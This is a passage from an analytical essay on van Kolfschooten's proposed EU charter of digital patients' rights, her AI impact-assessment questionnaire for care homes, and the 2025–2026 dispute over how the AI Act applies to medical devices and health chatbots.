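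Judges could still use a non-binding charter to interpret existing rights. The Court of Justice held in its 1989 Grimaldi judgment that national courts must take EU recommendations into consideration. It is less certain that governments would adopt a charter. In 2002 the Active Citizenship Network, a civil-society organisation, published a European Charter of Patients' Rights, one of the three documents from which van Kolfschooten derived her core rights. According to the network's *Opening Remarks* (2025), campaigners were still seeking official recognition for that charter in May 2025.

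The later Regulation would need a legal basis, and van Kolfschooten names four treaty articles that might provide one, depending on the Regulation's content. Two of them, on data protection and the single market, are the basis for the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/327* (2025) on the European Health Data Space, which is binding and gives patients rights over their electronic health data. The charter's data rights could be made binding on the same basis.

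Her other rights are harder to base on a treaty article. The article on discrimination requires unanimity in the Council, the obstacle she wanted to avoid. The public health article largely rules out harmonising national health laws. The single-market article requires a real connection to trade, and van Kolfschooten notes that the EU may not use it for a law whose sole aim is to protect health. A right to human contact in a nursing home has little to do with trade in AI systems. One Regulation containing all nineteen rights would therefore be vulnerable to a legal challenge.

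Van Kolfschooten replies that the EU has already taken over much of the regulation from member states. Because the AI Act harmonises the rules for AI systems, member states generally cannot add requirements that keep a compliant system off the market, so she thinks the EU should supply the rights as well. This argument is persuasive for requirements on the software but less so for the conversation between doctor and patient, because a national law requiring doctors to disclose their use of AI would not stop anyone from selling the system.

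### Whom the charter would bind

Van Kolfschooten writes that patients' rights must extend to private actors, because technology companies and private care providers have growing influence over healthcare. Her scope clause does not achieve this, because it copies its list of who must respect the rights from the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. That list covers EU institutions, and member states only when they implement EU law, but not private hospitals or developers. The clause does give the rights to anyone who receives or seeks healthcare in a member state, however that care is organised or financed, so patients of private clinics hold them too.

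Courts could narrow this gap a little. Van Kolfschooten notes that the Court of Justice interprets "public" broadly. The Court has also applied a few fundamental rights directly between private parties, including the ban on discrimination, but only where the right is precise enough to work without further legislation. "Meaningful human contact" probably is not. A Regulation could solve the problem by explicitly imposing duties on hospitals and developers, as the GDPR does with organisations that process personal data, but van Kolfschooten would then have to drop the clause she copied.

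The restriction to EU law also causes difficulty in public hospitals. A member state implements EU law when its authorities enforce the AI Act, but it is much less clear that a doctor does so when she explains an AI-supported diagnosis under national consent rules. Van Kolfschooten considers the scope broad enough because EU law already covers medical devices, health data and clinical trials, and she hopes member states will voluntarily apply the rights more widely. Her definition of healthcare also requires a health professional, so it excludes people who use a health app on their own.

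### The objections from the neurorights debate

Neurorights are proposed human rights against the misuse of technology that reads or alters brain activity. Van Kolfschooten reports four criticisms of neurorights and accepts that critics could say similar things about digital patients' rights. Borbón and Borbón argued that existing rights to privacy, equality and freedom of thought already provide the protection. Bublitz warned that new rights could devalue old ones. Moreu Carbonell thought it more important to enforce existing rights, and Ligthart and colleagues suggested that precise laws would be more effective than new rights.

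Van Kolfschooten concedes that a charter cannot protect patients on its own. She writes that the EU should also adopt specific rules for AI in healthcare and give patients ways to enforce their rights in court. She still thinks a list of rights is worth having because it makes harm to patients visible and helps courts apply general human rights to medical cases.

That is a reasonable answer on enforcement, but it does not settle whether the new rights are redundant. Van Kolfschooten derives each of them from existing law so that judges can use the charter to interpret that law. The more closely a right follows existing law, the less it adds. This criticism applies most to the rights to access new technologies and to mental privacy, and least to the right to refuse, which she did not find in European law. She does not directly answer the warning about devaluation. A shorter charter, limited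 to rights that patients do not already have, would be easier to defend against it.

### A questionnaire for care homes and hospitals

Van Kolfschooten also recommends practical tools for health professionals, for example to help them choose an AI system. She had already proposed one to the Dutch health-law association in April 2024 in *Artificiële intelligentie in de ouderenzorg* (2024). The English version is *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (2025), a chapter in the European Yearbook on Human Rights.

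Her patients' rights impact assessment, which she presents as an outline, is a questionnaire that care providers complete themselves to inform their decisions about AI. She designed it for elderly care, where staff shortages make AI attractive. It is meant to help institutions, health professionals and informal carers who struggle to work out how to use AI while respecting older patients' rights.

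A care home might assess a camera that detects falls, an example from *AI in healthcare* (2025), a University of Amsterdam interview with van Kolfschooten. Using the five groups of rights, the home would start with access and ask whether the camera recognises falls by residents who use walking frames or wheelchairs. On privacy, it would ask who can see the images, how long the system keeps them, and whether a floor sensor could detect falls without filming bedrooms. On information, it would consider how to explain the camera to a resident with dementia and to the relative who represents her. On autonomy, it would ask whether she can refuse the camera and still have someone check on her at night. For remedy, it would need records that show what happened if the camera missed a fall, and a person to whom the family can complain.

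Suppose the home plans to stop its night rounds once the cameras work, and discovers during the assessment that a resident who refuses a camera would then see nobody until morning. It could keep the rounds for her, buy a different system or abandon the purchase. Each option would require money or staff time, and the home probably wanted cameras to save staff time. A self-assessment has no legal force of its own, and the organisation that wants the system also judges the result.

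Rights can also conflict. The camera intrudes on a resident's privacy, but it may prevent her from lying injured on the floor for hours. The home cannot determine which right should prevail from a list of affected rights alone. In *Human rights and Artificial Intelligence in healthcare-related settings*, Molbæk-Steensig and Scheinin (2025) propose a structured method for reconciling rights, which could complement van Kolfschooten's questionnaire.

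Apparently, no one has tried the tool in practice. No title in the University of Basel's *Publications*, a list of her work up to November 2026, mentions a trial. It is therefore unknown how long the questionnaire takes to complete, whether two care homes would judge the same system alike, or whether using it changes what they buy.

The impact assessment also has competitors. *Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes* (Gerards, Muis and colleagues, 2026) updates a general human rights assessment for algorithms that Utrecht University developed for the Dutch interior ministry. VGN (2026), the Dutch association of disability care providers, offers a 38-question tool for algorithms in care that draws on this assessment and others. The VGN tool leaves out privacy risks, which belong in the separate data protection assessment that the GDPR requires for risky processing. A care home is unlikely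 to complete another voluntary form unless it reveals something these assessments miss.

### Article 27 of the AI Act

Article 27 of the AI Act requires some deployers to carry out a similar assessment. Before first using the system, the deployer must describe how, for how long and how often it will use it, who is likely to be affected, and what specific harm they could suffer. It must also describe the human oversight and what it will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. It must then report the results to the market surveillance authority, whereas Van Kolfschooten's questionnaire does not provide for reporting to anyone outside the organisation.

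However, Article 27 applies only to the high-risk systems in Annex III, as does the right to an explanation in Article 86. Annex III leaves out most AI medical devices, so a public hospital would have to assess an emergency triage system but not its lung-nodule detector.

Elderly care also falls largely outside Article 27. In her 2024 slides, van Kolfschooten classed sensors and cameras for elderly care as low-risk, which means the article does not cover the fall camera. The Amsterdam interview also mentions AI that estimates the risk of depression. If its manufacturer intends it for diagnosis, it is a medical device, which Article 27 does not cover either. A voluntary questionnaire is therefore most useful for systems that are not subject to the compulsory assessment. Van Kolfschooten's questions could improve the template that the EU's AI Office must produce for Article 27, but this would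 not extend the duty to more systems.

### What she asks of hospitals and radiologists

In her January 2026 opinion piece in European Radiology, van Kolfschooten recommended the charter, professional guidelines on AI in radiology, and continuous education, AuntMinnieEurope reported. Radiologists and hospitals can start on the guidelines and education without waiting for the EU.

Van Kolfschooten based her case for education partly on the AI Act's literacy duty. She argued that hospitals and clinicians who use high-risk AI need both technical knowledge and the ability to assess risks to patients. Article 4 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, covered AI systems of every risk class, but it required providers and deployers only to do their best to ensure that staff had sufficient AI literacy. In November 2025 the Commission proposed replacing it with a softer duty on member states and itself to encourage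 training. Her case for education does not depend on Article 4. In an August 2026 interview with Vahlensieck (2026), *AI in cardiology*, she again called for medical training to include AI, and for hospitals and researchers to measure whether AI benefits patients as well as its technical performance.

In her MemoRad article, she says the guidelines should settle when and how a radiologist records an AI result in the patient's file, how to handle false positives, and what to tell the patient. She cites a study of almost 5,000 women in which a breast-screening system produced more false positives for Black women and for women aged 71 to 80. Guidelines could include advice for radiologists to take particular care with these patients' results. Potočnik and Fujs (2025) also see a need for guidelines, warning in *Navigating uncharted waters* that without standardised ones, hospitals and companies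 will apply the AI Act to radiology inconsistently.

Professional guidelines may help patients sooner than the charter. Courts and disciplinary boards often judge doctors by the standards of their profession, so a guideline that requires radiologists to disclose their use of AI could have legal consequences without any new EU power. But guidelines could differ between countries, which is the problem the charter is meant to solve.

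### Where patients would have a say

Van Kolfschooten wants patient organisations to help write the guidelines, together with health professionals, lawyers and ethicists. Her impact assessment is also meant for informal carers, who may speak for an older patient when a family or care home considers an AI system. She says little about how this participation should work, and the MemoRad article does not explain who would choose the patient organisations or what happens if they disagree with the doctors. The charter lets patients complain after something has gone wrong, but gives them no role in selecting AI systems, overseeing their use or setting standards.

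The omission is striking because the 2002 charter she drew on included such a role. Votta, presenting the charter for the Active Citizenship Network, listed a right to participate in health policymaking alongside its fourteen patients' rights. Patients' groups still want such a role. The European Heart Network's *A Patient Call to Action For a Trustworthy EHDS* (2026) calls for community representation in the design and implementation of the European Health Data Space, and for clear national oversight.

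In *Ethische data assistent*, Meijering and Botjes (2026) offer a more concrete model for disability care. They suggest that an institution appoint an outside advisory group to review its technology choices every year. The group could include ethicists, care professionals and people who have received care. A care home could show such a group its completed impact assessment before buying the fall cameras, and the residents' representatives could then ask who will do the night rounds.

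## The dispute over medical AI in the amended AI Act, and health chatbots, 2025–2026

Van Kolfschooten designed her charter and questionnaire to add to the duties the AI Act places on medical AI. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed removing most of those duties, and in 2026 she publicly argued for keeping them.

### Section A and Section B

Annex I of the AI Act lists the EU product laws whose products can contain high-risk AI, and the dispute was about which of its two sections should include the MDR. The Act's high-risk duties apply directly to products covered by the laws in Section A, including medical devices. Section B contains the laws on cars and aircraft, among others. AI in those products can still be classed as high-risk, but the duties apply only if the EU later writes them into the sector's own rules.

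Under the amended text, very little of the Act applies directly to products under Section B, mainly the classification rule, an article on testing in real-world conditions, and the final provisions. If the MDR moved there, the provider of a lung-nodule detector would have no duty under the Act to check its training data for bias, and the hospital would have no duty under the Act to assign qualified staff to oversee the system. Patients would also lose their right under Article 85 to complain to a market surveillance authority.

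### Two proposals in a month

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI. It left the MDR in Section A and kept the high-risk duties for medical devices, but changed when they would start. According to MedTech Europe's *Digital Omnibus Consultation* (2026), the duties would apply to devices twelve months after the Commission confirmed that standards and other support were ready, and on 2 August 2028 at the latest. Notified bodies could also submit a single application for designation under both the MDR and the AI Act.

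On 16 December the Commission proposed a revision of the MDR and of its sister regulation on laboratory tests, the IVDR. This second proposal would move both regulations to Section B. The Commission expected the whole reform, including the parts unrelated to AI, to save 3.3 billion euros a year, according to the European Parliament's *Simplifying and reducing the burden of the rules on medical devices* (2025). In the Petrie-Flom Center's *Simplification or Back to Square One?*, Palmieri and Nolte pointed out that the Commission could reinstate some of the AI duties later but had drafted no rules for doing so. They also noted that the Commission's digital department had written the first proposal and its health department the second. A Commission official told RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, that the aim was to avoid duplication and keep the device rules primary.

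The European Parliament then voted by a large majority on 26 March 2026 to amend the Omnibus to move the MDR and IVDR to Section B, Medical Device Network reported. The Council of the EU wanted to leave them in Section A.

### A high-risk label without the duties

In a narrative review of these plans, Van Kolfschooten, Solaiman and Onitiu argued that medical AI would keep its high-risk classification but lose the duties that give the classification its meaning, such as those on data governance, human oversight and monitoring after sale. Device law would again be the main protection, with no guarantee of equivalent rules for AI. In the abstract, they attribute this effect to both the Omnibus and the MDR proposal. That is correct for Parliament's version of the Omnibus but not for the Commission's original.

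The same three scholars, van Kolfschooten, Solaiman and Onitiu, wrote *Medical AI at risk*, which Health Action International published two days before Parliament's vote. In it, they asked members to reject the amendments and gave four reasons.

They wanted safeguards to apply at once because hospitals already use medical AI, and they objected that replacement rules in the MDR would depend on future decisions with no fixed date or content. The argument from urgency is weak, because keeping the MDR in Section A would not have protected patients in 2026 either. The high-risk duties for devices had not yet started to apply. The objection to the replacement rules is better, since the existing duties at least had a text and a timetable.

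They also argued that device law assesses safety and performance but does not fully address biased training data or unequal results between groups of patients. According to Palmieri and Nolte, the MDCG guidance acknowledges that the MDR does not explicitly address risks specific to AI.

Their third reason, about hospitals, is the most persuasive. The MDR deals mainly with manufacturers, so copying their AI duties into it would leave out hospitals' duties. The final Omnibus shows how easily this can happen. It did move one product law, on machinery, to Section B, and it requires the Commission to write AI requirements into that law. Its list of AI Act provisions to reflect covers the technical requirements and several of the provider's duties but omits Article 26, which contains the main duties of deployers. If the EU had used the same list for medical devices, hospitals would have lost those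 duties.

The machinery rules also weaken the brief's argument about timing. The replacement requirements must apply by 2 August 2028, when the original duties start for other products. So the EU can move a sector to Section B without leaving a gap if it sets a deadline.

Finally, the three authors doubted that the change would simplify anything, because each sector would need its own AI rules and these could diverge.

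### The manufacturers' case

MedTech Europe, the medical technology trade association, wanted AI requirements for devices to apply through the MDR alone. Olbrechts (2026), its director for digital health, denied in *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* that Parliament had weakened the safeguards. He said Parliament had kept the requirements on oversight, transparency and data and changed only who would assess compliance and how. Under the MDR, a company that makes software for detecting cancer in tissue samples must already prove clinical validity and monitor the product. He argued that a separate procedure for the AI component would repeat that work without adding a useful check.

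Olbrechts accepted his opponents' point about the transition. He asked the Commission to quickly write specific AI requirements into the MDR, with clear dates, because patients could not wait years for standards. Even a supporter of the move, interviewed by Medical Device Network, expected a "disorderly transition".

The two camps disagreed less about manufacturers than their language suggests. Team-NB, an association of notified bodies, said developers would have faced the same requirements in either section, directly under the AI Act or through the MDR. That supports Olbrechts's claim about safeguards, assuming the EU would have copied all of them. But Team-NB also said the law provides for one integrated assessment in either case, so Section A would not necessarily lead to the separate procedure he warned about.

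The industry has a better argument about capacity. Team-NB warned that notified bodies may need a fresh designation under the AI Act, and MedTech Europe said in its consultation response that people with the necessary AI expertise are scarce. Another problem is that the AI Act uses the concept of a "substantial modification", while guidance under the MDR uses "significant change". A manufacturer that updates an algorithm may have to apply both tests to find out whether a notified body must examine it again. If this holds back an update that finds more tumours, patients are harmed. Nobody can measure such delays yet because the duties have not started.

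### What the EU adopted

On 28 April 2026 negotiators failed to agree, but they reached a compromise on 6 May. In *AI Act deal lands* (2026), MedTech Europe conceded that the Council's position had prevailed and attributed the exemption for industrial AI to pressure from Germany. Parliament approved the text in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The law took effect on 27 July (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026).

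The MDR remains in Section A, so medical AI is still subject to high-risk duties. As a concession to manufacturers, a new Article 2(13) requires the Commission to specify by 2 August 2027 where it will limit particular duties because device law already gives equivalent or better protection. The limits may not reduce the overall level of protection, and either Parliament or the Council can block them within three months.

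This power covers the technical requirements and many duties of providers and suppliers. It does not cover Article 26, so the Commission cannot use it to relieve hospitals of their duties as deployers. The Commission could plausibly use it to limit the rules on risk management, because the MDR already requires manufacturers to manage risks throughout a device's life. Equivalence would be much harder to show for the rules on biased data, given what the MDCG acknowledges in its guidance.

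Two smaller changes also affect hospitals. The amended Act weakens the AI literacy duty, so providers and deployers must take measures to support AI literacy but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. It also lets hospitals process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to look for bias when this is strictly necessary and other data would not be enough. This could help them find the unequal results in everyday use that van Kolfschooten thought EU law neglected, although this provision does not require them to look.

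### How long the delay is

The Omnibus delayed the high-risk duties for medical devices by one year, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The 2024 Act generally applied from August 2026 but allowed an extra year for AI in products such as medical devices. Accounts of the previous start date differ. MedTech Europe correctly gave it as 2 August 2027 in its March consultation response, but gave it as 2 August 2026 in June 2026.

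The delay will be much longer for some products. A manufacturer that sells the first unit of a nodule detector before the new date may keep selling the same model without meeting the high-risk duties, unless it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, which may help patients in some public hospitals, but a private clinic could lawfully use an unchanged older model for years.

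In August 2026 van Kolfschooten told ICT&Health that the final text was positive for patients and struck "a much better balance" than earlier versions. She accepted that organisations need time to prepare but warned that long delays would create uncertainty and postpone important safeguards. The exemption for older models gives her more reason to worry than the one-year postponement does.

### A critic defends product law

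Van Kolfschooten had criticised the EU since 2021 for regulating medical AI as a product, but in 2026 she defended that regulation. The two positions are compatible because she had objected that product duties give patients no claims of their own, and removing those duties would not have changed that.

Many of the rights she proposes also depend on those duties. A radiologist can explain a nodule detector's result only if the provider has documented how the system works and where it performs badly. A patient who sues over a missed tumour will need the system's logs, and a right to human review helps little if nobody at the hospital has learned to oversee the system. The Omnibus therefore protects the basis for her proposals but adopts none of them, and the final text gives patients no right to refuse the nodule detector.

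The outcome may not last either, because the Commission's MDR proposal is still before the legislators. Parliament's public health committee has approved a version that largely keeps the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The full Parliament was due to vote in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos de productos* (2026), and the Council must also agree. MedTech Europe calls the revision the "critical vehicle" for what it failed to obtain in the Omnibus. If the legislators keep the move to Section B, medical devices could lose the high-risk duties before those duties take effect. That is less likely because the Council insisted on Section A in May.

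### Why a general chatbot is not a medical device

All of this concerns software that its manufacturer presents as medical. But many people now ask ChatGPT or similar chatbots about their symptoms, and developers present these chatbots as general assistants.

Whether software counts as a medical device under the MDR depends on its intended purpose, which is the use the manufacturer describes on the label, in the instructions, in advertising and in the clinical evaluation. What users do with the software is not enough to make it a medical device. Chatbot companies use their terms of service to avoid this classification. Many terms say that the product is not intended to give medical advice, according to Khaleej Times' *Frustrated by the medical system, patients turn to AI*, yet the chatbots routinely suggest diagnoses, interpret laboratory results and advise on treatment. Most models no longer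 show a disclaimer when someone asks about health.

A chatbot outside the MDR is not high-risk as a medical device. Its provider must still tell users that they are dealing with AI and comply with the AI Act's ban on harmful manipulation, and the developer of the underlying model has separate duties. None of these rules requires anyone to test whether the health advice is correct. A company that sells a symptom checker for diagnosis must produce clinical evidence for it, even though the two products may answer the same question.

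Advertising limits this freedom. A company that promotes its chatbot as a way to diagnose disease gives it a medical purpose, regardless of its terms of service. *Opportunities and Risks of Generative AI through the Health Information Journey* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have launched ChatGPT Health and Claude for Healthcare. Such products are harder to present as general assistants, but one that only explains a test result in plain language might still fall outside the MDR.

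Van Kolfschooten discussed health chatbots in a 2025 commentary on an article about confIAnce, a medical chatbot whose developers were seeking certification. She compared it with general tools such as ChatGPT, which health professionals use to summarise records and draft messages to patients. According to Law for Health and Life, her former research centre in Amsterdam, she warned that these tools are in a regulatory grey area and can spread misinformation, breach privacy and reproduce bias. She called for stricter policies and clinical guidelines.

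The AI Act can shift responsibility to the hospital in such cases. An organisation that makes a general system high-risk by giving it a new purpose becomes its provider. The original developer must then supply documentation and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. In that case, the hospital can have a provider's duties but little of the information it needs to fulfil them.

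### Search summaries and "shadow health systems"

Search engines now also give AI-generated health answers to people who never chose to consult a chatbot. In *Invisible prescribers*, van Kolfschooten (2025) discussed Google's AI Overviews, which appear above the search results. Someone who asks whether ibuprofen is safe with blood pressure tablets used to get links to health agencies, hospitals, patient forums and blogs, but now sees a single, confidently worded answer first. She reports that such summaries reduce visits to the websites by 40 to 60 per cent, and argues that patients lose the chance to compare sources and prepare questions for their doctor.

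Her argument assumes that people used to compare the links, but many probably read only the first one. An example from DeVerna and colleagues shows how a summary can mislead even these readers. One of the researchers searched for a gallstone diet and got a summary citing a Mayo Clinic article about a diet said to remove gallstones. Anyone who opened the article would have learned that it called the remedy ineffective and risky.

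About a third of adults used AI for health information or advice as of March 2026, according to a poll cited by DeVerna and colleagues. They write that chatbots can help people by translating medical jargon, answering at any hour and sparing them embarrassment. They also report that answers in languages other than English are substantially less accurate and less consistent, which matters for most of the EU.

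In a later co-authored paper, van Kolfschooten described chatbots as "shadow health systems". She told ICT&Health that chatbots now perform functions of a healthcare system by assessing symptoms, supporting people with mental health problems and advising on lifestyle, but operate outside its clinical pathways and its rules on quality and accountability. Her own charter would not close this gap because it covers only care that involves a health professional.

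For general-purpose AI, she recommends testing before release, a clear definition of where people may use the system, continuous monitoring, and reporting of serious incidents. In riskier settings such as healthcare, she would add clinical validation, human oversight and clear routes for escalation. Some of these measures are practical for a chatbot. A developer can test whether its system tells a user with chest pain to call an ambulance, and regulators could demand the results. Human oversight is much less realistic when millions of people hold private conversations with the same system.

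She also notes that the Commission can add new uses to the AI Act's high-risk list. However, it can do so only within the areas already listed, which do not include healthcare as a whole. Classification would again depend on intended purpose, so a developer that disclaims medical use might still avoid the high-risk category.

The Omnibus may offer more immediate help. It gives the EU's AI Office sole authority over many systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, which would include ChatGPT. The Commission receives similar powers over AI built into very large search engines. Its supervision of that AI starts with the risk assessments that the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, already requires, and these must cover risks to public health. The Commission could therefore question Google about misleading health summaries without first proving that they are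 medical devices. However, this supervision concerns risks to the public at large, and would not give a legal claim to a person who had followed bad advice.

### Books, OpenEvidence and unofficial use

ICT&Health put several objections to her, including that people have always taken health advice from books, websites and search engines, which nobody regulated in this way. Van Kolfschooten answered that a book gives everyone the same information, whereas a chatbot holds a personal conversation, interprets symptoms and may replace contact with a professional. This is a good reason to treat chatbots differently from books, but it applies less well to the search summaries she criticised in 2025, which answer a query without asking about the user's symptoms.

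A second objection was that regulation drives useful tools away. OpenEvidence, an American service that helps doctors find and apply medical evidence, withdrew from the EU and the United Kingdom in April 2026. ICT&Health reported that 65 per cent of physicians in the United States used it. Its notice, reproduced in HLRnet's *OpenEvidence* (2026), attributed the withdrawal to "mounting regulatory uncertainty" and named the AI Act among other rules.

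Van Kolfschooten replied that one withdrawal does not show that Europe is hostile to clinical AI. She said that European companies are developing alternatives based on national guidelines, and that a tool designed for American healthcare cannot simply be used in Europe as it is. The British withdrawal suggests that the AI Act is not the whole explanation, since the Act does not apply in the UK, although Telehealth and Telecare Aware's *OpenEvidence app access terminated in the UK and EU* notes that British guidance has taken a similar approach. The company also complained of uncertainty while the EU was still negotiating which duties would apply and when, so clearer rules might have kept it in Europe even if they were strict.

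Still, her reply does not show that European doctors have lost nothing. She named no alternative to OpenEvidence and cited no comparison of their answers. If the American tool is better, doctors and their patients are worse off until a European product catches up.

The interviewer also pointed out that many clinicians use AI tools unofficially, even where their employer prohibits them. Van Kolfschooten agreed that bans by individual organisations are unlikely to work, and saw the unofficial use as a sign that the tools may meet a clinical need. She favoured reconsidering the bans and offering guidelines for responsible use or safe alternatives, alongside the professional ethics and disciplinary rules that already bind doctors. This would serve patients' right to information better than a ban that staff ignore, because a doctor who is allowed to use a tool can tell the patient about it and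 record its use in the patient's file.
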